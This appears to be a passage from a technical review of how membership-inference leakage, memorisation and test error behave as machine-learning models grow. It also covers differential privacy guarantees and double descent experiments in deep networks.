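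Ridge regularisation removes the peak in test error, but Tan and colleagues found that it increases leakage from highly overparameterised models when the attacker doesn't have the label. In calculations with n = 1,000 and D = 10 million, a larger penalty λ never reduced the best attack's advantage. Simulations with 100 examples showed the same pattern.

A ridge penalty shrinks outputs on both training and new examples, but it shrinks those on new examples slightly more, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The shrinkage common to both gives no protection, because an attacker who knows λ can scale the outputs back up. For a very strong penalty, the formulas give training outputs γ + 1 times the variance of new outputs, compared with γ − 1 times without a penalty.

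A penalty has a different effect on an attacker who knows the label. The model no longer fits its training labels exactly, so the attacker can't identify training examples by checking for zero loss. Under a very strong penalty, the rescaled output on a training example is its label plus interference from the other examples, while the rescaled output on a new example is only interference. The attacker's best advantage is then (2/π) × arctan(√γ/2). The table compares the two attackers when D is far larger than p.

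| γ | Without the label: no penalty | Without the label: very strong penalty | With the label: no penalty | With the label: very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 101 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.87 |

Ridge's harmful effect is therefore small for very large models and occurs only with attacks that don't use the label. Near the threshold, a strong penalty helps against both attackers. It can also help below the threshold. *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in a regression with ten examples and five features, the attacker's advantage fell as the penalty grew.

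Another possible defence is to add random noise to the model's outputs. Tan and colleagues compared this with using fewer features and found almost the same trade-off between test error and leakage. Both defences increase the variance of the output on new examples, and test error rises by about as much as that variance does. The members' variance stays at 1 + σ², so the advantage also changes in the same way under both.

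This equivalence assumes, unusually, that the model's operator adds noise only to non-members' outputs, which would require checking each query against the training set. With n = 100 and p = D = 3,000, adding noise of variance 1.93 to those outputs would reduce the advantage from 0.67 to zero. Adding the same noise to every output would leave an advantage of about 0.16, because members' outputs would still vary more. Either way, the test error would nearly double.

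### Logistic regression: outputs pulled towards the label

In *A Blessing of Dimensionality*, Tan and colleagues study logistic regression with two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and an attacker who knows the label. The model's output z is a weighted sum of the features, and the probability it assigns to class 1 is s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises the average cross-entropy loss plus a ridge penalty of λ/(2p) times the squared length of the weights.

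The output on a new example is fairly easy to analyse, because the model does not depend on that example. A training example has influenced the weights, which makes its output harder to describe. The paper's main technical result relates the two cases. Let v be the output the model would have given if it had trained without the example, and let y be the label. When n and p are large, the output after training on it follows the same distribution as the solution z of

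z = v + c × (y − s(z))

The training output z is the held-out output v pulled towards the label. The strength of the pull, c, depends on the penalty, the features and the ratio γ, but is the same for every example. The function that maps v to z, called a proximal operator, returns the z that minimises c times the loss plus half the squared distance from v.

Training on a class 1 example with c = 2 moves the output to about 0.68 if the model would otherwise have been undecided (v = 0). This raises the probability of class 1 from 50% to 66%. The output moves by only 0.2 if the model would already have been confident and right (v = 2), and by 1.3 if it would have been confident and wrong (v = −2). The output therefore moves most for surprising examples, which fits the finding of Dorseuil and colleagues for linear regression. In tests with about 500 training examples, the predicted distributions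 closely matched the outputs of trained models.

A second theorem shows that, when all the features have similar variances, the advantage of even a simple loss-threshold attack tends to 1 as the number of parameters grows with λ fixed. The proof shows that c grows at least in proportion to γ, so training pulls each training output far towards its label and the loss on it tends to zero. Outputs on new examples shrink towards zero, where the model gives both classes equal probability and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Any fixed cutoff between 0 and ln 2 therefore eventually separates members from non-members.

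A fixed λ gives little protection because the penalty is λ/(2p) times the squared length of the weights. As p grows, the penalty weakens while the total variance of the inputs stays the same, so fitting each individual label incurs a smaller penalty. To keep regularisation equally strong relative to the data, λ would have to grow in proportion to p.

With similar features, though, a model that allows perfect membership inference has again learned almost nothing. When n is tiny compared with p, its weights barely align with the true ones, and its accuracy on new examples approaches 50%.

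### When the large model predicts well

To study useful models, Tan and colleagues use two groups of features. The d strong features contain all the signal and have a total variance of 1. The p − d weak features have a fixed total variance η and are unrelated to the label, but they can absorb noise. This arrangement makes overfitting benign. As p grows, the number of training examples per strong feature, n/d, stays fixed.

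They prove that adding weak features lowers test error in the limit of a very strong penalty. They also state that the advantage tends to 1 at any fixed λ, but their proof does not establish this for the two-group model. The proof requires outputs on new examples to shrink to zero, but the strong features keep those outputs large when n/d is fixed. It also relies on a bound that fails when the variance of the strong features grows relative to that of the weak ones.

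A direct calculation shows that the advantage of the fixed-cutoff attack instead tends to the test error. The loss on every training example still tends to zero, but so does the loss on each new example that the model classifies correctly, so the attack can identify only the non-members that the model misclassifies. An attack with a separate standard for each example can do better, but the theorem does not show that it becomes perfect.

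The trade-off remains but is milder. Tan and colleagues plot a setting with five examples per strong feature, η = 1 and a strong signal. When they chose λ to minimise test error, adding weak features reduced the error and increased the best attack's advantage. The limit of a very strong penalty, where the models still predict far better than chance and leakage is far from total, gives an idea of the size of the effect. In that limit, their formulas imply that test error falls from about 22% to 17% as p rises from 2d to many times d, while the advantage rises from about 0.25 to 0.35.

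Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier. They trained them on three kinds of artificial data and on random projections of CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. In each case, leakage rose with the number of features even as validation error fell. However, they used regularisation below the interpolation threshold and almost none above it, so any comparison across the threshold partly reflects that change.

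Small nonlinear networks can also predict well and still expose their training data. *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates a membership attack on networks trained on 20 high-dimensional Gaussian examples. The networks correctly classified all their training examples and over 85% of new ones. Like benign overfitting, the attack relies on independent inputs being almost perpendicular in high dimensions.

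### Why regularisation helps in one paper and hurts in the other

In *A Blessing of Dimensionality*, stronger regularisation reduces leakage. This differs from *Parameters or Privacy* partly because of what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the label can check whether the model's output is unusually close to it, and regularisation weakens this signal. Without the label, an attacker can only look for unusually large outputs, which still stand out after regularisation shrinks all outputs. The ridge table above shows both effects in the same model.

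How easily a training example can be detected also depends on the features. In logistic regression with a very strong penalty, it depends on the ratio of the example's pull towards its label to the spread of outputs on new examples. If all features are equally strong, this ratio is √γ, so it grows without limit as parameters are added. In the two-group setting with five examples per strong feature, the ratio never exceeds 0.9, because the strong features also make outputs on new examples vary, which makes an example's own contribution harder to detect.

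The penalty can therefore limit what weak features store about individual examples while the strong features still support good predictions. Calculations for the two-group model show that larger models can leak less than smaller ones at the same test error, if the models are accurate enough and λ is tuned to their size. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks trained with early stopping. Neither the calculations nor the experiments prove that the pattern holds in general.

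## Whether leakage can be avoided: lower bounds and differential privacy

The linear models described so far leak training data under particular training methods, mainly exact fitting and ridge regression. Another method might predict equally well without exposing its training examples. Some theoretical results identify tasks in which no accurate method can avoid memorisation, while others show that very large models can have a formal privacy guarantee with little loss of accuracy. Most of the apparent conflict between these results comes from their different assumptions about the data.

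### Rare examples and the long tail

In 2020 Vitaly Feldman proposed that networks memorise because natural data has a long tail, meaning that many rare subgroups together make up a large share of it. Suppose a network is trained to name animals from 10,000 photographs, only one of which shows an all-black fox, and that it would label black foxes as cats if that photograph were removed. The network can label the next black fox correctly only because its answer depends on that one example, which means it has memorised the example by the counterfactual definition.

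The network cannot tell whether the photograph represents a small but real subgroup or an oddity that will never recur. Feldman's argument concerns the cost of ignoring it. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, restate the key formula. If a subgroup appears exactly once among n training examples, its expected share of the population is

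E[a²(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[a(1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹]

where a is the frequency of a subgroup and E is an average over subgroups.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs show subgroups that appear only once. If half of all rare subgroups have a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and half have a frequency of 1 in a million, the formula gives each subgroup that appears once an expected frequency of 0.97 in 10,000. A network that memorises none of the 1,000 photographs could then lose up to 9.7 percentage points of test accuracy. If subgroups instead have a frequency of either 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, almost every subgroup that appears once has a frequency of 1 in a million, and memorising none of the photographs lowers test accuracy by 0.1 points. Memorising single examples is therefore worthwhile only when many subgroups have a frequency of around 1/n.

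Feldman and Zhang tested the argument on real image datasets. They removed the training examples with memorisation scores above a cutoff, retrained the networks, and found that test accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random examples. They also found test images that networks classified correctly largely because of one memorised training image, and the two images often looked nearly identical. Some of the benefit of memorisation may therefore come from near-duplicate photographs rather than rare kinds of object.

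This experiment concerns memorised labels, so it does not show that accurate models must store the training examples themselves. A network could learn from a photograph to label black foxes as foxes without storing anything else about the photograph.

### Tasks that require irrelevant detail

Brown and colleagues (2021) constructed a task in which accurate models do have to store them. Each example is a string of d bits. Each class fixes the bits at roughly √d positions, and the remaining bits are random. A learner that has seen only one example of a class cannot tell which positions are fixed.

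Suppose d is 10,000 and each class fixes 400 positions. A learner that stores its one example can compare it with a new string. A string from the same class matches it in about 5,200 positions and an unrelated string in about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50 in both cases. A cutoff of 5,100 gives an error rate of about 2%. If the learner stores only 1,000 randomly chosen positions, the averages are 520 and 500 with a standard deviation of about 16, and the error rate rises to about 26%. Good accuracy therefore requires storing most of the string, although 96% of it is unrelated to the class. When most classes have one example, every accurate learner must store a number of bits proportional to nd, which is a constant fraction of the training set.

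Feldman and colleagues extended this result to other kinds of data and to classes with several examples. They measure unintended memorisation, the information a model holds about its particular training examples beyond what it knows of the general pattern:

unintended memorisation = I(model; training data) − I(model; true pattern)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof starts from the fact that a model can learn about new examples of a class only through the training examples. Each new example is only weakly related to the training examples, so at most a small fraction ρ of the model's information about them is also information about the new one. Accurate classification requires a constant amount of information about the new example, so the model must contain about 1/ρ times as much about the training data. A second calculation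 shows that little of this information is about the true pattern.

Suppose the examples of a class form a Gaussian cluster in d dimensions, placed so that one example is just enough to recognise the class. If the class has n examples, ρ is about n/d, so the model must memorise about d/n bits. Ignoring constant factors, for d = 10,000 this is 10,000 bits with one example and 1,000 with ten. Averaging several examples reduces the noise in each coordinate, so the model can classify well from fewer coordinates. In the bit-string task the requirement falls faster, by a factor of about four with each additional example, because a position where two examples differ cannot be one of the fixed positions.

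Simple algorithms come within logarithmic factors of these lower bounds, so for these tasks only more data can substantially reduce memorisation without losing accuracy. In a mixture of many clusters, the clusters with the fewest training examples contribute most to the total memorisation. The bounds measure how much information is stored, but do not show that an outsider can use it to identify anyone.

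### Convex problems where accurate learners expose their data

In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) prove a result about identification in stochastic convex optimisation, where a learner chooses a parameter vector to minimise its expected loss on new data and the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped or flat) function of the parameters. In their main example, each data point z has d coordinates, each equal to +1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is minus the inner product of z with the parameter vector. The best vector of length 1 points in the direction of the data's mean.

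Suppose that n = 100, d = 100,000 and the data distribution's mean is close to zero. If a learner outputs the average of its training points, that average has an inner product of about 0.01 with each of them. Its inner product with a fresh point is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003. The inner product for a training point is therefore about 32 standard deviations above what is expected for a fresh point.

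Using a different learner does not avoid this leakage. An accurate output must correlate with the unknown mean, and the learner's only information about the mean comes from its training points, so the output must correlate with them too. Let α be the excess error, meaning the expected loss minus the lowest achievable loss. Reaching an excess error of α requires on the order of 1/α² training points. Attias and colleagues prove that for every learner that needs no more than this, up to logarithmic factors, there is a data distribution on which an adversary can identify on the order of 1/α² of the training points, while almost never mistaking a fresh point for a training point. Up to logarithmic factors, the adversary therefore identifies a constant fraction of the training set. The result requires d to be larger than about n² log n, which is far into the overparameterised regime.

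The fraction is constant only for learners that use no more data than they need. A learner with a much larger dataset can train on a random subset of about 1/α² points, so the rest have no effect on the model.

Lower accuracy also permits privacy. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, locate the point at which leakage becomes unavoidable. When lengths are measured in the usual way, the best excess error for any learner is about 1/√n. For a learner with a differential privacy guarantee of strength ε, explained below, it is about

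1/√n + √d/(εn)

With 10,000 training points, a million dimensions and ε = 1, these two errors are about 0.01 and 0.11, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Some learners reach an error of 0.11 without exposing any training points, but every learner that reaches 0.03 exposes on the order of 1,000 of them for some data distribution. The gap between the private error and the level where this proof of exposure applies is only logarithmic.

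This sharp division does not extend to all learning problems. One exception is learning a cutoff on a line, where everything above the cutoff belongs to one class and everything below to the other. No differentially private method can learn this task in general when there are infinitely many possible cutoffs. But an ordinary learner need not expose many people, because the cutoff depends on only a few nearby examples. Voitovych and colleagues prove that for any family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension v, a standard measure of flexibility, some learner exposes at most about v log² n training examples. A formal guarantee for everyone in the training data can therefore be impossible even when a learner can avoid exposing most of them.

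Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, question whether leakage is necessary, even in the convex problem of Attias and colleagues. They take any trained model, project its parameters onto random directions whose number is proportional to log n, add noise, and map the result back to the original space. On average over the random projection, the new model has almost the same generalisation gap as the original. Yet any adversary who identifies a constant fraction of the training points with some probability must also mistake a fresh point for a training point with at least that probability. A related theorem covers test error as well as the gap.

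This does not contradict the lower bound, which assumes parameter vectors of bounded length. The squared length of the compressed model's parameter vector grows roughly in proportion to d/log n, so in the dimensions the lower bound requires, it increases without limit as n grows. The construction also benefits from the linear loss, because large random errors on individual points can cancel in the average. In a classifier, such errors could change many individual answers. Whether leakage is necessary therefore depends on which models one allows, but the result does not provide a practical defence.

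### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one training example on the outcome of training. Let A be a randomised training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the outcome does not depend on any individual example, so the model learns nothing. The term δ allows a small probability that the main guarantee fails, and practitioners usually set it below 1/n. The guarantee is called pure when δ = 0.

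The inequality applies to every attack on the trained model, including one by an adversary who knows all the other training examples. It limits both the membership advantage and the share of members an attack can find at a given false positive rate. The limits for pure differential privacy are as follows.

| ε | Largest ratio of probabilities | Largest membership advantage | Most members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
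|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.46 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.76 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.96 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.999 | 99.97% |

Che and colleagues prove that the limit on membership advantage, tanh(ε/2), is also the exact limit on the counterfactual memorisation of one example. Practitioners commonly choose an ε from 1 to 8. At ε = 8, the guarantee alone rules out almost no membership attack, although real attacks may do much worse than the limit allows.

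Even a weak privacy guarantee can make extraction unlikely. An adversary with one guess at a random six-digit number has a one-in-a-million chance without access to the model. With access to a model trained with ε = 8, the chance is at most 2,981 in a million, or 0.3%. Che and colleagues give a general rule that the chance of extraction in m guesses stays below t if the secret contains at least 1.44ε + log₂(m/t) bits of unpredictability.

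The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is private gradient descent, which changes ordinary gradient descent as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each training example.
2. Clip each gradient, meaning shorten it to a length C if it is longer, so that no example can move the parameters far.
3. Average the clipped gradients and take a step in the direction that reduces the loss.
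4. Add Gaussian noise to every parameter.
5. Stop after a fixed number of steps, because each one reveals a little more about the data.

The noise must increase with the clipping length C and the planned length of training, and decrease with n and ε. If τ is the number of steps times the step size, the noise that accumulates in each parameter has a standard deviation of up to about

2Cτ√(8 log(1/δ)) / (nε)

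Stopping early is thus part of the guarantee here, unlike the informal use of early stopping as a defence.

### Why older bounds worsen with model size

If training adds independent noise of the same size to each of p parameters, the length of the noise vector is proportional to √p. The noise therefore moves a network with a hundred times as many parameters ten times as far from where it would otherwise have gone. For this reason, some researchers restricted private training to a small subset or subspace of the parameters.

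The standard bounds have the same form. *Privacy for free in the overparameterized regime* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) reviews more than a decade of them. For convex problems with parameters in a bounded region, the 2019 bound on the excess error is proportional to 1/√n + √p/(nε). With n = 50,000 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.006 for 100,000 parameters and 0.06 for 10 million.

The multiplying factor, which is the size of the region times the steepness of the loss, matters even more. In the random features model studied below it is of order n, which makes the bound useless. Several later bounds remove the explicit dependence on p, but in this model they still allow an error as large as that of always predicting zero. Large private models may still perform well, but these bounds are too weak to prove it.

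### When privacy costs almost nothing

Bombari and Mondelli analysed private gradient descent directly in the random features model of Mei and Montanari, in which training adjusts only the p output weights. They compared the test loss of the private model with that of ordinary gradient descent run to convergence. If d is the number of input dimensions, the difference is at most of order

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2))

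ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound does not contain p. As the problem grows, it goes to zero when n is much larger than d but much smaller than d^(3/2), and ε is much larger than d/n. It can go to zero even if ε does too, so the guarantee can become stronger while its cost vanishes.

The noise formula above shows why the factor of √p cancels. Each example's gradient grows in proportion to √p as the model gets wider, so the clipping length C must too. But a wider model needs less training time, with τ proportional to d/p. The noise in each parameter is therefore of order d/(nε√p). A prediction combines the noise from all p parameters, which multiplies it by about √p and leaves d/(nε). The other two terms in the bound come from stopping early.

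Intuitively, privacy adds little test error because there are surplus samples. In this model, the test error of ordinary gradient descent reaches a plateau once the number of examples n is proportional to d, and stays there until n reaches d^(3/2). Further examples within this range barely improve the ordinary model, but they reduce each individual's influence, so the private model can reach a similar test error.

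The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of parameters p must be at least of order n². Bombari and Mondelli expect p much larger than n to be sufficient, but have not proved it.
- The number of examples n must exceed d log² d by a growing factor and be much smaller than d^(3/2)/log³ d.
- The labels must be bounded, the inputs must vary substantially in every direction, and very large values in any direction must be extremely rare. The hidden units must use a suitable nonlinear function, such as tanh.

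Convergence is also slow. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and about 3,000 input dimensions, so with ε = 1 the three terms are 0.06, 0.24 and 0.55, before any constants or logarithms. The last two terms add up to at least 2/d^(1/8) for any n, which is 0.74 for 3,000 dimensions. The condition on p would require billions of parameters. The theorem establishes a trend as problems grow, but gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of this size.

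Experiments suggest that the trend also holds outside the theorem's conditions. Bombari and Mondelli trained random features models on n = 2,000 artificial examples with d = 100 input dimensions. The theorem does not cover this case because n is larger than d^(3/2), which is 1,000. With ordinary gradient descent, test loss peaked at p = n as usual. With private training at ε = 4, it fell steadily as p grew and levelled off close to the ordinary model's loss. The peak is missing because early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty.

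In the longer version of the paper, Bombari and Mondelli also trained both layers of a network on 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They varied the width so that the number of parameters ranged from about 10⁴ to 10⁷. Private test accuracy rose until about 10⁵ parameters and then stayed level, so more parameters do not always make private training worse. At a fixed width of 1,000 hidden units, the gap between private and ordinary training narrowed as the number of examples grew.

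These results depend on carefully tuning the clipping length and training time for each model size. In theory, the best training time scales as d/p, so researchers can tune a small random features model and adjust the training time for a large one.

Liao, Needell and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Random Feature Model*, add noise only once, after training, to the coefficients of the minimum-norm solution. The noise each coefficient needs shrinks in proportion to 1/√p, so the length of the whole noise vector does not grow with the model's size. In their experiments, the method predicted better than earlier private methods for random features. But in their formula the noise does not shrink as the number of training examples grows, so the method lacks the benefit that private gradient descent gets from surplus samples.

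### Privately trained large models

Experiments on larger networks had already cast doubt on the √p argument. Bombari and Mondelli cite a 2022 study by De and colleagues, in which private image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet improved with model size after careful tuning. Other studies from that year found that larger language models also did better with private fine-tuning. The privacy guarantee for these language models covers only the fine-tuning data, not the original training data.

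In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google said the model was about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Private training is therefore feasible at this scale, but it still greatly reduces performance. Because the guarantee applies to individual sequences, a fact that occurs in many sequences has weaker protection than one that occurs in a single sequence.

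Private training also takes more time and memory, because it requires a separate gradient for every example rather than an ordinary batch gradient. According to Bombari and Mondelli, developers in 2025 were still divided between reducing the number of trainable parameters and using larger models.

### How far the two theories conflict

For a subgroup with one training example, accuracy and privacy do conflict. Suppose a network trained without the photograph of the black fox would label black foxes correctly 1% of the time. By the definition of differential privacy, adding the photograph can multiply that probability by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, a private network is therefore right at most 2.7% of the time, however many parameters it has. If a non-private network would label all such subgroups correctly after one example each, a private one loses more than 9 of the 9.7 percentage points calculated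 earlier.

The limit rises quickly with the number of examples. Applying the definition repeatedly gives a maximum of 7% for two photographs of black foxes, 20% for three, 55% for four and 83% for five. Privacy at ε = 1 therefore allows a network to learn about small subgroups, but not about those that appear only once or twice. At ε = 8 the definition allows a network to learn almost fully from one example, but it also allows almost any membership attack to succeed.

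Bombari and Mondelli's theorem does not contradict this, because it assumes that very large values in any direction are extremely rare, which excludes such long tails. In the Gaussian clusters of Feldman and colleagues, a learner can recognise a cluster from one example only if the cluster's members all lie far out in a common direction. A cluster with a frequency of 1/n would put far more examples there than the theorem permits. The plateau also conflicts with the long-tail argument, in which each additional example of a new subgroup makes the model more accurate, so no samples are surplus.

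The lower bounds for convex problems differ from the random features result because of the dimension of the data. Rarity does not explain the difference, since these bounds concern average error. Attias and colleagues study a problem with as many parameters as data dimensions, and far more of both than examples. The learner has to estimate a separate unknown quantity in each dimension. In the random features model, p can be very large while the inputs have fewer dimensions than there are examples. Extra parameters then add little that the model must learn about the data, and they need not increase the accuracy lost to privacy.

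Even when privacy reduces average accuracy only slightly, most of the reduction can fall on a few people. Liao and colleagues cite studies in which private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. In their own random features models, privacy reduced performance by similar amounts across groups, which they attribute to the features giving every input the same length. Equal lengths remove one source of unequal treatment, but a private model is still limited in how much it can learn from a subgroup's only example.

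## Experiments on test error as networks grow and train longer

The exact theory of the peak assumes fixed features, so the evidence that feature-learning networks also show double descent comes from experiments. Researchers train a series of networks that differ only in size, training time or number of training examples, and compare their test errors.

### The first curves

Belkin and colleagues began with random features, which the theory covers. They fitted 10,000 handwritten digits by least squares, using N random waves as features and choosing the minimum-norm solution when N was above 10,000. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model was useless for classifying new digits. With more waves, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak, and it was lowest in the limiting model with infinitely many waves.

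The length of the coefficient vector also peaked at N = 10,000 and then fell. In a smaller demonstration, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points on a plane with 40 random features and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the second was visibly smoother, and its coefficient vector was less than a quarter as long after rescaling for the number of features. With more features, more curves can pass through the same points, so the one with the shortest coefficient vector can be smoother.

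Networks with one hidden layer were harder to study because training often leaves small networks at poor solutions, and variation between runs can hide the double descent curve. Belkin and colleagues therefore started each network below the interpolation threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one. They started networks above the threshold from random weights, so the procedure changed exactly where they expected test error to peak. In a control experiment with random starts at every size, the results varied more, but double descent was still discernible.

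They also suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked the curve because its peak is narrow, so tests at widely spaced model sizes can miss it, and because practitioners usually stop training once the error on held-out data stops improving.

### Deep networks and noisy labels

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the same curve in the networks that practitioners used. They trained three families:

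- **ResNet18s**, image networks with 18 layers. The four groups of layers have k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and the width k went up to 64, the standard size.
- **Five-layer convolutional networks (CNNs)** with the same pattern of widths. At k = 64 this network has 1,558,026 parameters and can exceed 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.
- **Transformers**, the kind of network behind modern language models, trained here to translate German or English sentences.

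The ResNets trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, and most of the CNNs for 500,000 gradient steps. Most runs used no explicit regularisation. In some series, Nakkiran and colleagues gave between 5% and 20% of the training images a random wrong label. They drew the wrong labels once, before training, so the labels were the same in every epoch.

| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak over width | Peak over epochs |
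|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, CNN (stochastic gradient descent) | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10, CNN (stochastic gradient descent) | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, CNN | None | Yes | No |
| Translation, transformer | None | Yes | No |

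On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off near the threshold, and this plateau grew into a peak as the share of wrong labels rose. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, a peak appeared without any added noise.

The peak in test error was generally near the smallest width at which a network could fit almost all its training labels. It moved to wider networks when the labels were harder to fit, for example because of more label noise, more training examples or data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images).

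Counting parameters does not locate the interpolation threshold nearly as well. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 20% label noise and found the CNNs' threshold at width 15. A network of that width has only about 87,000 parameters, while the rule of one parameter per output per example would require 500,000. The rule applies to fitting ten numbers exactly for each image, but a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score.

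### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on the whole training procedure. The effective model complexity (EMC) of a procedure is the largest number of examples it can fit:

EMC = the largest n for which the average training error is at most ε

They set ε to 0.1 by rule of thumb. They hypothesise that when EMC is well below or well above the actual number of training examples, any change that raises EMC should lower test error. When EMC is close to that number, such a change may lower or raise test error.

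Effective model complexity (EMC) is the number of examples a network can fit under a given training procedure, so the effects of width and epochs can be compared directly with the size of the training set. Suppose a network can fit 20,000 images after 100 epochs and 50,000 after 1,000 epochs. The hypothesis predicts that test error will peak near epoch 100 with 20,000 training images and near epoch 1,000 with 50,000. Widening the network raises EMC at every epoch, so the peak comes earlier. If training always lasts 100 epochs, increasing the training set from 5,000 images to 20,000 moves the network from the overparameterised side into the critical range.

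Finally, more data can hurt performance. Additional examples lower the curve of test error against model size, but they also shift its peak towards larger models. For some transformers, the shift outweighed the improvement, so training on 18,000 sentence pairs gave a higher test loss than training on 4,000. For CNNs on CIFAR-10, the two effects cancelled over a range of widths, and training on four times as many images did not improve test error. Much smaller and much larger networks did benefit from the additional images.

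Older measures of complexity cannot explain these shifts. The VC dimension, for instance, depends on what a family of models could fit under any labelling, so it stays the same when labels become noisier or training lasts longer, even though both changes move the test-error peak.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way of choosing ε for EMC and no definition of "well below" or "well above". Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, add that EMC is often impossible to compute for overparameterised models, because this requires enlarging the dataset until training fails. More importantly, EMC can be used to predict where test error will peak, but it does not explain why.

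Nakkiran and colleagues draw on the theory of linear models to explain double descent. In that theory, a model at the threshold has only one exact fit to the training data, while a larger model has many, and training finds one that noise disturbs less. Nakkiran and colleagues believe something similar happens in deep networks but call the mechanism there an open question.

They also doubt that the peak requires random label errors. If a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn determined which labels were wrong, an ideal predictor that knew the rule could predict every label, but the network's test error would peak just as it does with random errors. On this view, the peak depends on how badly the labels fit the patterns a network can easily learn, which would explain the peaks on clean CIFAR-100.

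### Why test error can fall again during training

With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell during training, rose as the network came close to fitting its training labels, and then fell again. In a medium-sized network that could only just fit the labels by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, but did not fall again. In the smallest networks, it kept falling. Nakkiran and colleagues found the pattern with three optimisers and three learning-rate schedules. In some runs with 10% noise, the final error was lower than the first minimum, so someone who stopped training at the first rise would have missed the best network.

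Double descent over epochs needs a separate explanation, because training a network for longer does not make new exact fits available as widening it does. The minimum-norm argument would apply only if the network first fitted the noise in a harmful way and then replaced that fit with a less harmful one. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) also stresses that a theory must follow the whole course of learning, and it traces observations of the pattern back to Baldi and Chauvin in 1991.

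Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed an explanation based on features that a model learns at different speeds. Linear regression shows how this works. Gradient descent learns each direction of the data at its own speed r, which is higher where the inputs vary more. After time t, the contribution of a group of directions with the same speed to the excess test error is

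a × e^(−2rt) + c × (1 − e^(−rt))²

where a is the signal the model has yet to learn at the start and c is the error that fitted noise causes in the end. Each group thus has its own U-shaped curve: the first term falls as the model learns the signal, and the second rises as it fits the noise.

Suppose there are 100 fast directions with speed 1 and 10 slow directions with speed 0.01. Both groups contain the same amount of signal (a = 1). Every direction picks up the same amount of noise, so c is 1 for the fast group and 0.1 for the slow group.

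| Time | Error from fast directions | Error from slow directions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.89 |
| 240 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.09 |

The total test error falls, rises and falls again because the two U-shaped curves have their lowest points at different times. The second fall happens because the model learns the slow directions, while the noise it has fitted in the fast ones remains. This pattern can occur even if the model has fewer parameters than training examples and never interpolates.

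The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to adjust how fast each group learns. If both groups learned at the same speed, the total would follow a single U-shaped curve with a minimum of 0.71. If they reached their best points at the same time, the minimum would be 0.59, well below anything in the table. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists Heckel and Yilmaz's rules for giving each layer its own learning rate among the methods that double descent inspired.

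The account also fits the experimental finding that, in noisy image data, test error rises over epochs only when the share of wrong labels exceeds a critical level. In the example, cutting the noise to a tenth makes the total error fall steadily until near the end, because error in the slow directions falls faster than error in the fast ones rises. EMC does not predict a critical level, since a large network passes the threshold during training whether or not its labels are noisy.

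The 2024 analysis of two-layer linear networks identifies a possible cause of epoch-wise double descent that is absent from single-layer models such as linear regression. This would add to the effect of differences in input variance, which set the learning speeds.

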